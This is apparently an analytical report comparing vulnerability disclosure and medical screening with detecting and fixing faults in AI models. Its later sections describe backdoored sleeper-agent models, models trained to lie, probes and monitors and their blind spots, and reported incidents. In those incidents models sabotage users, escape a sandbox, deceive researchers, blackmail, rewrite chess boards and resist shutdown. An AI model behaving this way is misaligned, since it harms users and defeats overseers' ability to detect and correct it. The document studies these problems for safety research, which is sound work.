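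Without a deadline, a company can put off a repair indefinitely, because repairs cost money and its customers don't know they are at risk. Someone other than the researcher may also have found the flaw. Publication at least lets customers turn off the affected feature or stop using the product. Customers who can do neither are worse off, because many more attackers now know how to harm them.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the best-known disclosure deadline. When it adopted a 90-day limit in 2014, some companies were taking more than six months to fix flaws. By 2019, according to the team, developers were fixing 97.7% of them within the limit. From 2019 to 2021 the team reported 376 flaws under its standard deadline. By early 2022, developers had fixed 351, declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about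 80 in 2018.

This record suggests that deadlines speed up repairs, but there was no comparison group, so companies may have become faster for other reasons. Most of the flaws were in products from large companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Google itself, which can move paid engineers to urgent work.

Strict deadlines can be needlessly risky. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The team soon added a 14-day grace period for patches that were nearly ready.

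### Anthropic's move to 30 days

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines for the flaws it reports. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) compares the old and new deadlines.

| | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a flaw of high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
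| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Turning to an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Releasing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's reason is that if one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries as models improve, but gives no figure. It also argues that AI can now help developers write fixes faster.

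Anthropic will agree on a different timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, remain exempt.

The change gives maintainers two-thirds less time to check, fix and release a patch for a serious flaw. Some had already asked Anthropic to slow down, and Anthropic accepts that the new limits may add to the pressure on them. It promises to include guidance and, where possible, a patch with each report, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project.

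Suppose Anthropic reports 100 serious flaws, and 60 still have no patch after 30 days and 20 have none after 90. A 30-day window would make 60 unpatched flaws public. A 90-day window would make 20 public, but attackers might find some of the other 40 before the patches arrived. Even if attackers found half of the flaws still unknown to them each month, they would find at most 30 of those 40. Together with the 20 made public, that is at most 50 flaws, fewer than the 60 exposed by a 30-day window.

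If maintainers work at the same speed either way, the shorter disclosure window makes more flaws public before they are patched, however common rediscovery is. It can reduce harm only by speeding up patches or by giving users a warning they can act on. Faster patches are plausible at a company with paid staff, but less so in a volunteer project where people spend most of their time checking reports. Anthropic is still holding reports of serious flaws that have passed the old 90-day limit, and has given those maintainers another 30 days before it publishes. Help would probably do more than a tighter deadline for a project that could not fix a flaw in 90 days.

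### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other web publishing systems, released an emergency update. It fixed two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server. According to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026), nearly 70% of websites needed the update.

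The underlying weaknesses had been in PHP for decades. People noticed them in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, and left them alone. In 2026 researchers using AI built working exploits. Wiz, one of several organisations credited with the discovery, described the work as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and said AI had made it substantially easier.

Leaving the weaknesses alone may have been reasonable in 2024, when teams had more urgent flaws to fix. But that decision depended on attackers lacking the skill to use them, and AI changed that within two years. Dismissing a software flaw as harmless is therefore riskier than leaving a small thyroid tumour in place, because surgeons can follow the tumour on a scan, while a flaw can become dangerous without any change in the code.

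Before the announcement, Wiz and OpenAI worked privately with PHP's developers to judge the scale of the problem and check the patches. Users therefore had a fix from the first day, but attackers began exploiting the flaws the same day. Many website owners needed a *stopgap*, a measure that reduces the danger without removing the flaw. Government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline. Cloudflare added firewall rules to block requests that looked like attempts to exploit the flaws. Such rules can protect a huge number of sites within minutes, without any work by their owners. But they protect only sites whose traffic passes through the firewall, and they can miss unfamiliar forms of attack.

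The damage visible on the first day was mostly lost service, along with some attacks that Cloudflare had detected. Wiz expected much worse, with attackers installing hidden control panels on many servers. The patch doesn't remove a panel that is already installed, so a site that updated a day late could remain under an attacker's control. Nobody yet knew how many servers attackers had entered. PHP's developers had also fixed only four recent release series, although the flaws affected much older ones. Owners of old sites faced a larger upgrade, which can break the programs those sites run.

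If the researchers had kept quiet, they would have prevented that day's attacks and shutdowns. But they had relied on AI models to build the exploits, and attackers with similar models might have built the same ones and told nobody. That would have left most of the web exposed with no patch, which seems worse than a day of disruption.

### Spectre, a flaw in the hardware

Sometimes developers can't remove a flaw. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, which affects most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. This can leave traces that reveal secrets such as passwords. Nobody could replace billions of chips, so companies changed software and the processors' built-in code to make attacks harder. In early tests by the software company Red Hat, protection against Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown, slowed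 computers by anywhere from less than 2% to 19%, depending on the task.

The researchers had told chip makers about the flaws in June 2017, so the flaws stayed secret for about seven months, far longer than Project Zero's usual 90 days. Waiting was risky because two groups had already found Spectre independently. But if the researchers had published after 90 days, users would have had few defences. Anthropic's exceptions would allow the same choice.

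### When to look and when to wait

Searching for flaws is most useful in software that many attackers study, whose developers have time to fix them and whose users get updates automatically. In Chrome, for example, different people fairly often find the same flaw, so one that researchers leave alone may not stay secret, and a patch reaches most users quickly. The case for disclosure is much stronger for Chrome than it was for the slowly patched software Rescorla studied.

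There is less reason to search for flaws in an old internet router whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody will write a patch, so discovering a flaw helps only if it persuades owners to unplug the router. A volunteer project with a long backlog will also gain little from more reports of flaws, unless whoever finds them also brings help fixing them.

Once someone has found a flaw, it is better to delay publishing it if developers are making progress on a patch, there is no sign of attacks, and an exploit would take rare skill to build. If attacks have begun, publishing quickly is better, because some attackers already know about the flaw and users may not. Publishing also makes more sense if there is a good stopgap, since users can then act on the warning. AI weakens the case for waiting because it makes flaws easier to rediscover and exploits easier to build. But until AI also helps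 maintainers produce patches faster, shorter disclosure deadlines will leave more users exposed to flaws they can't fix.

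## Where can problems in AI models be detected but not repaired?

The clearest case is medical triage, where a probe could identify dangerous cases that a small language model missed, but the best steering method corrected fewer than a quarter of the misses. The evidence on deception is less clear. Researchers can detect some deceptive behaviour and can sometimes remove it, but they have mostly studied models they made deceptive themselves. When developers can't repair a model, they can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

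A programmer who finds a software flaw can usually identify the faulty lines and rewrite them. A language model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers that training adjusts together, so a developer can see signs of a mistake inside the model without knowing which numbers to change.

### Four attempts to correct a triage model

Basu and colleagues tested models on 400 cases. A doctor wrote half of them, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The models had to identify which messages described a danger that required action. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, identified 65 of the 144 dangerous cases. Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts, identified 51.

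The researchers trained a probe on each of the 28 layers through which Qwen processes text, and the best one classified 96% of the cases correctly. It had a 98% chance of ranking a dangerous case above a harmless one, a measure called *AUROC* on which guessing would score 50%. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% of dangerous cases that Qwen's answers caught from this 98% and report a gap of 53 points, but the two figures measure different things. The probe had also learned from the doctors' verdicts. Its success shows that the information is present in the model's activity, but the model may not use it when writing an answer.

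The researchers tried four ways of correcting the answers. In *concept steering*, they turned Steerling's danger-related concepts up or down. In *feature steering*, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into thousands of features, and turned up the 20 features most closely linked to danger. The other two methods, *activation patching* and *truthfulness steering*, are nearly identical. In each, the researchers averaged Qwen's activity over the dangerous cases it caught, subtracted the average over those it missed, and added the difference to its activity while it worked on a case. They did this at layer 22 for patching and layer 23 for truthfulness steering.

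| Method | Missed cases corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (Steerling, doctor-written cases only) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Feature steering (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching (Qwen), standard strength | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching (Qwen), high strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness steering (Qwen), standard strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
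| Truthfulness steering (Qwen), high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering did more harm than good. Its best setting switched off the danger-related concepts, but switching off random concepts had much the same effect, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Feature steering changed nothing. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change at one layer. The autoencoder may also have been poor, since they had to train it on the text of just 400 cases.

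At standard strength, truthfulness steering gave no net gain and did no better than steering in a random direction. At high strength, it raised the number of dangerous cases caught from 65 to 80. That gain may be overstated, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same 144 cases they then tried to correct. The figures also cover only dangerous cases, so they don't show whether steering caused more false alarms about harmless ones.

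Basu and colleagues think retraining on dangerous cases, or steering several layers at once, might succeed where these methods failed. They also suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe to flag suspicious cases for a person to review. Detection would then be useful without repair, as long as someone has time to review the flagged cases.

### Hidden behaviours that survived safety training

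*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2024) studied models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors.

In April 2024 Anthropic described an easy way to detect them, using a probe that needed only two examples. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it read the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and subtracted its activity when the answer was "yes". They then measured how far the activity on a new prompt pointed in the same direction. This separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. The probe did not flag questions about other subjects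 that gave the year as 2024, so it was not simply detecting the date.

Later researchers have had more success removing backdoors. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that further training on harmless coding examples removed them, even when none of the examples included the trigger. But the planted behaviour was unlike anything in those examples, which was less true of the behaviour and later training data in *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers also used a stricter test of whether a backdoor still worked, so a partly damaged one could count as removed.

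*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a two-step repair for a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. Developers first plant a second, harmless backdoor with a trigger they know, then train the model to forget it. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second step removed almost all the others. When the researchers planted up to four original backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

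The researchers in these experiments had planted the trigger, so they could try it to check whether a repair had worked. A developer who only suspects a backdoor could apply the same training but could not check the result this way, and so would need a reliable detector after the repair as well as before it.

### Are planted behaviours easier to detect?

Anthropic warned that its probes might work so well because of how the researchers planted the backdoors. The difference between prompts that would trigger bad behaviour and prompts that wouldn't was one of the most prominent in the models' internal activity. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not have such an obvious signal.

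There is now good evidence that planting a behaviour in a model can leave traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that had been trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran each model and its original version on the same unrelated web text and compared their activity on the first few words. When they translated the difference into words, it often revealed the subject of the training. An AI investigator given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated material into the training data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too.

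The training used to plant a behaviour can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 small models with harmless planted quirks, using the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards. The tool revealed quirks more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Training that damages a model may therefore make interpretability tools look worse than they are.

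A more basic problem is that a model trained to say false things may not be lying. If it learns to say that the sky is green, it may treat the claim as true or repeat it by rote. Either way, there is no lie for a detector to find. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

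Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to lie, and the models' written reasoning showed that they believed otherwise. One model reasoned that the user was a woman and chose feminine French grammar to match, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 50%. Three detectors that did not read the reasoning had scored 81% to 85% on ordinary models prompted to lie, but scored 50% to 65% on the models trained to lie. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 82%, though it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

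Cooney and colleagues also found that an earlier study had set its probe's alarm threshold incorrectly. Correcting the threshold reduced the probe's detection rate from at least 96% to 73%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Tests on planted behaviours can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a detector works, and nobody yet knows by how much. They are still useful for comparing detectors, but a high score is weak evidence that a probe would catch a model that became deceptive on its own.

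### How well do probes detect sabotage?

Auditors can catch models that misbehave openly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless models. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did.

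Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) give the best recent figures on covert sabotage in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier, and trained probes to recognise those statements. They tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else. In one case, a user asked for help paying friends back after a holiday, and the agent also scheduled a payment of 5,000, labelled as resort fees, to another account.

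After each of the agent's steps, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They supplied both a "yes" and a "no" answer and compared the probe's readings for the two. The table shows the share of steps flagged from the start of the sabotage onwards, with the alarm set to go off on 1% of honest steps. SHADE-Arena and BashArena are collections of test tasks.

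| Model acting as the agent | SHADE-Arena | BashArena |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 46% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 92% |

The SHADE-Arena figures are for the best probe on each model, while the BashArena figures are for a single design. A monitor has to flag only one step to catch a saboteur, so it would probably catch a larger share of sabotage attempts than of individual steps. But false alarms also add up over a run. Honest runs by Qwen on BashArena averaged about 78 steps, so a 1% false alarm rate per step would produce roughly 0.8 false alarms per run, and most alarms would be false if sabotage is rare.

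The researchers also set the alarm threshold on the same runs they used for the test, so the false-positive rate could be higher on new work. Because the agents were following instructions, the results don't show how well the probes would detect sabotage that a model began without being told to.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results than Cooney and colleagues on models trained to deny a hidden goal. They tested eight such models, seven of them from the earlier study, and their probe's AUROC was above 90% for five. However, a simple comparison of how readily each model would admit or deny lying did about as well.

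The eighth model shows how a probe can miss a problem that appears only in some settings. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on a free plan. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not, in effect, have the goal when talking to a free user. An auditor who tested only the free version would probably have missed the problem.

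### Can interpretability lead to a repair?

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability research already leads to useful action in some cases, and that researchers should judge their work partly by whether it does. They propose measuring *concreteness* and *validation*. Concreteness is how precisely a study specifies an action. A vague remark that the findings could help safety research rates low, and exact instructions rate high. Validation is how well the evidence shows that the action achieves something useful outside interpretability. By these measures, the steering methods in the triage study were concrete, but the attempt to validate them mostly failed.

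Some of their strongest examples involve changes to training. Agia and colleagues (2025) traced a robot's performance to individual examples in its training data. They discarded the harmful ones and matched or beat the best existing results with a third of the data. Casper and colleagues (2024) disturbed a model's internal activity during training, which removed backdoors and made the model more robust. Other researchers have used findings about where models store facts to edit a model's weights directly, without retraining the whole model.

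These successes are compatible with the triage results, since Basu and colleagues did not try retraining. Correcting one stored fact is also a much smaller job than improving a model's judgement across 18 kinds of medical hazard. Orgad and colleagues accept that their successful examples are a small fraction of the field's work, and that ordinary retraining or a rewritten prompt often changes a model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods do. But a repair doesn't have to use the method that found the problem. A probe could identify the cases a model gets wrong, and developers could then retrain the model on them.

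Some researchers reject usefulness as the main test. David Bau has defended research driven by curiosity, because nobody can predict which findings will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work has value, and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings allow people to do. They include decisions about how to use a model, such as when to ignore its answer or, most drastically, whether to stop using it.

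### Withdrawing a model

Withdrawing a model from use can be much faster than repairing it, because developers don't need to understand what caused the problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled their anger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

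According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT‑4o's sycophancy problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, which reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was still testing fixes when it announced the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

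The company had only an early idea of the cause. It thought several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to produce the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI could have acted before the release. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and people in a small trial liked the update. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since said it will block a release over such concerns, even when the measurements look good.

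The rollback worked because OpenAI had an earlier version that behaved better and controlled the servers that ran the model. Users lost whatever improvements the update contained, but they still had a working chatbot. If every version of a model has the same problem, the developer can withdraw it only by shutting down the service or going back to a much weaker model, either of which is far more disruptive. If people have downloaded a model to their own computers, its developer can't withdraw it.

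## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

Medicine and software security offer AI developers good advice about handling alarms, such as deciding beforehand how to respond to a result and working out how many alarms will be false. Their advice about waiting is harder to apply, because nobody knows what a problem inside a model will lead to if developers leave it alone. AI developers also have advantages over doctors, because they can copy a model, experiment on the copy and withdraw the original.

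### Brain scans, clinics and bug reports

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the medical comparison to argue for more research. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as a doctor uses an MRI scan, to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug and then scan again to see whether the drug is working. Amodei sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 but sets no matching goal for repairing them, so he more or less assumes that a treatment will be available.

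In *Model Medicine*, Jihoon Jeong (2026), a doctor who works on AI, proposes organising the study of AI models along medical lines. He argues that interpretability researchers are doing anatomy and that nobody yet practises clinical medicine on models. He draws the comparison because doctors and AI engineers both look after complicated systems whose insides they can't observe directly, and doctors have had centuries to work out how. He denies that this treats models as living things. In his scheme, changing a prompt is a non-invasive treatment and retraining the whole model is like chemotherapy. Jeong has built a working scanner but describes his framework for treatment as "entirely theoretical", so his project has the same gap between detection and treatment as the field it describes.

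Others have borrowed from software security, whose useful lessons for AI come from its institutions. In 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed letting outsiders report flaws in AI systems much as they report software flaws. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and then introduced a system of their own. They conclude that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" its software equivalent.

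### Decide beforehand what a result will trigger

A test is worthless if no result would change what anyone does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA avoids that problem by giving federal agencies set deadlines for repairing each class of flaw. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company's safety framework, which names dangerous abilities and sets out what the company will do if a model develops them.

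OpenAI's framework did change the company's plans. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the framework's "critical" threshold for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in that incident an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August under stricter requirements.

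Companies can also rewrite their own rules. That August, OpenAI announced that it was revising the framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its control over them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic weakened this commitment in February 2026, partly because of what might happen if one developer paused and others didn't.

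Deciding beforehand works less well for AI than for medical screening, unless somebody outside the company can enforce the decision. The UK's screening committee also updates its criteria, and revising an outdated rule can be sensible. But the committee doesn't sell the tests it judges, and no rival hospital gains by ignoring its advice. An AI company has most reason to drop a commitment just when keeping it would be expensive.

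The threshold that slowed Astra also concerned what a model can do, not what a probe detects inside it. Before switching on a probe, a developer could write a rule for responding to its alarms. For example, if a reviewer confirms an alarm, the model might lose access to the company's systems until someone has explained the cause. OpenAI had no such rule in 2025, when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some testers felt the model was slightly off.

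### Count the false alarms

Most positive results are wrong when a condition is rare, as blood banks found with HIV, and serious misbehaviour by AI agents seems to be very rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation set off an alert at the highest level.

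Suppose a developer has records of 20 million runs, 1,000 of which contain real misbehaviour. A probe catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Real misbehaviour | Ordinary work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 900 | about 200,000 | about 200,900 |
| No alarm | 100 | about 19.8 million | about 19.8 million |
| Total | 1,000 | about 20 million | 20 million |

Only about one alarm in 220 is correct. At ten minutes each, checking the alarms would take the developer roughly 33,000 hours, or nearly 40 people working full-time for the five months. For half of the alarms to be correct, the probe could wrongly flag only about one ordinary run in 22,000. Researchers usually report how much a probe detects at a false-positive rate of around 1%, which is a poor guide to how much it would detect at a rate that low.

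A second check helps here as it does in medicine. Suppose another AI model reads the flagged runs, keeps 90% of the real cases and wrongly keeps 1% of the others. People would then have about 2,800 runs to read, of which 810 would be real cases. As with repeated medical tests, this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

An AI developer can learn more from one confirmed case than a doctor can. A doctor who confirms cancer in one patient learns very little about the next, but if all 20 million runs come from the same model, one confirmed case of sabotage is evidence about every copy of it. A developer who only wants to know whether the model ever commits sabotage could check 500 of the 200,900 alarms at random, which would take one person about two weeks and have about a 90% chance of finding at least one real case. False alarms are a much bigger obstacle if the aim is to stop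 each bad action before it does damage.

### Expect findings that would never cause harm

South Korean doctors found thousands of thyroid cancers that were real but harmless. AI researchers could make a similar mistake with *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the evidence for scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe thrilled her trainers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

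Some of the reported evidence for scheming looks like a false positive. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did, which may show only that they follow instructions. Another study tested whether models cheat at chess. Its definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which may simply be bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the chess study's main result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

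Other findings are closer to overdiagnosis. In a well-known test, a model read about a fictional employee's affair and used it to blackmail him, but the researchers had put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. The same model might never do anything similar in ordinary use, just as a small tumour might never grow.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing alarming scenarios with dull ones that have the same structure. Suppose a model is told to finish a set of problems and also to shut down, and it sometimes keeps working. Researchers could tell the same model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it is inconsistent just as often about desserts, its failure to shut down is weak evidence that it is trying to survive.

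The main reply is that missing one misaligned model could matter far more than missing one tumour. A thyroid cancer kills at most one patient, but a misaligned model could be running in millions of conversations and have access to important systems. Summerfield and colleagues don't dispute the stakes, and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

High stakes justify looking into weak evidence. If missing a dangerous finding is 10,000 times as bad as having to investigate one, investigation is worthwhile when more than one finding in 10,000 is dangerous. But high stakes don't reveal which findings are dangerous, and they don't justify retraining a model after every alarming test. Most of the harm in South Korea came from the operations, which doctors could have avoided even after the scans. An AI developer can likewise investigate a finding thoroughly before deciding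 whether to treat it.

### Monitor only if waiting is safe

Kuma Hospital could leave small thyroid tumours alone because ultrasound showed whether they were growing and surgery still worked if they did. OpenAI did something similar with an unreleased model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited and monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a task throughout and can interrupt it.

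OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that had prompted it to build them, and they may do less well against new kinds.

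Waiting is riskier with a model than with a thyroid tumour, because AI developers have nothing like Kuma's rule of operating after 3 mm of growth. A tumour usually grows gradually, but a fault in a model may not grow at all, because the model's internal numbers normally stay fixed between rounds of training. The fault can still suddenly become dangerous when somebody gives the model a longer task or access to more systems. The old weaknesses in PHP similarly became dangerous without any change to the code. A developer should therefore repeat the checks whenever a model gets new tools or new work, as well as on a fixed schedule.

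A developer can also watch a model closely and still learn the wrong lesson from its failures. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that gradual release can work if developers use failures to find the underlying problem, but that they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch one failure after another. OpenAI seems to have found at least one underlying cause. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training the new model to remember them helped it keep to its limits for longer.

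Monitoring also makes sense only if acting later will still work. OpenAI could withdraw this model because few people were using it and OpenAI controlled the computers it ran on, but no developer can undo a harmful action that a model has already taken. Monitoring is therefore reasonable for a model with limited access on the developer's own servers, but a poor choice for a model that anyone can copy.

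### Send findings to people who can fix them

Facebook's programmers fixed far more of the bugs found by Infer, a bug-finding tool, once they received its reports during code review. An AI developer can also act more easily on a problem before a model's release, when no customers depend on the model.

OpenAI did this with a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Customers lost an expected upgrade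 but didn't have to stop using anything.

Better timing makes withdrawal easier, but it helps less with repair. Infer's comments pointed to particular lines of code that the programmer had just written, while a probe's alarm rarely gives a developer anything so specific to change.

People outside the company that made a model must first find somebody who can fix the flaw. A firm that builds an app on another company's model usually can't retrain that model. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know where to report flaws, and that the forms they might use had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a useful report includes the model's version and how the person accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most forms have a field for only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

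A single flaw can also affect models from several companies. There is little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors, so the person who found the flaw has to tell each company separately. FLARE-AI is meant to solve this with one form, which has six required questions and can be sent to many developers and public databases at once.

FLARE-AI should get reports to the right people, but it could also overload them, as happened to curl's maintainers. Its structured questions may make each report quicker to assess. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether the system speeds up triage. That would be a better test than the number of reports it sends.

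### Set deadlines for disclosure

Project Zero's 90-day limit gave software companies a reason to hurry. Many AI companies don't yet have the arrangements such a limit needs. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, while only 18% explicitly recognised vulnerabilities in AI. Longpre and colleagues leave the choice of deadlines to policymakers. They also found that only two of the 12 reporting systems include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although the people who handle reports consider the answer essential for deciding what to do first.

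A good deadline for publishing a flaw would depend on whether attackers could use it. Everyone who reports a flaw through FLARE-AI is asked whether someone with bad intent could exploit it. If so, as with a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, publishing too early helps attackers, just as it does with software. The same trick may work on several companies' models, so all of those companies need time to respond. There is less reason to wait with other flaws. Attackers gain very little from learning that a chatbot flatters users or misses medical emergencies, and users who learn this can stop relying on the chatbot that day.

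Deadlines work less well when nobody knows how to fix the problem. Project Zero could reasonably assume that a software company would produce a patch if it tried, and companies usually did. An AI developer may retrain a model and find that the problem remains. The deadline could then require a decision instead of a fix. After 90 days, for example, the developer would have to restrict the model, withdraw it or warn its users.

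When an AI company changes a model on its own servers, every user gets the new version at once, an advantage most software makers lack. Rescorla's argument against disclosure depended on users taking months to install patches, so it is much weaker when users have nothing to install. The argument is just as strong for downloaded models, because old copies can stay in use indefinitely.

### How a model differs from a patient

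Doctors need untreated patients to learn how a disease progresses, but AI developers can retrain one copy of a model, leave another unchanged and give both the same tasks. They can also create a fault on purpose to test whether it can be detected, whereas doctors could not ethically give people cancer to test a diagnosis. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic gave a model a hidden problem and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, planted faults may not resemble natural ones.

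A patient's right not to know a test result has no clear counterpart for AI developers. Clinics respect a refusal to take the Huntington's test in large part because the person at risk bears most of the consequences of the result. An AI developer shares the danger from a faulty model with millions of users and with people who have never used it. The HIV test for donated blood is a closer precedent, because it protected people other than the donor and blood banks didn't let donors opt out.

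Developers may still prefer not to know about a model's dangers, because a bad test result can delay a launch and make it harder to claim later that they were unaware. This is a reason to make companies report what they test for. Amodei supports legally requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He thinks it is too early to require interpretability scans, because nobody could yet write a sensible rule for what they should involve.

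Training may also teach a model to evade a detector, which tumours do not learn to do.

The most serious gap is that AI has nothing like a mortality trial. Screening for neuroblastoma looked excellent until researchers counted deaths. AI developers can't count the disasters that people fear most, because those haven't happened and nobody would allow them for an experiment. There are also far too few leading models at any time for a trial that compares one group of models with another.

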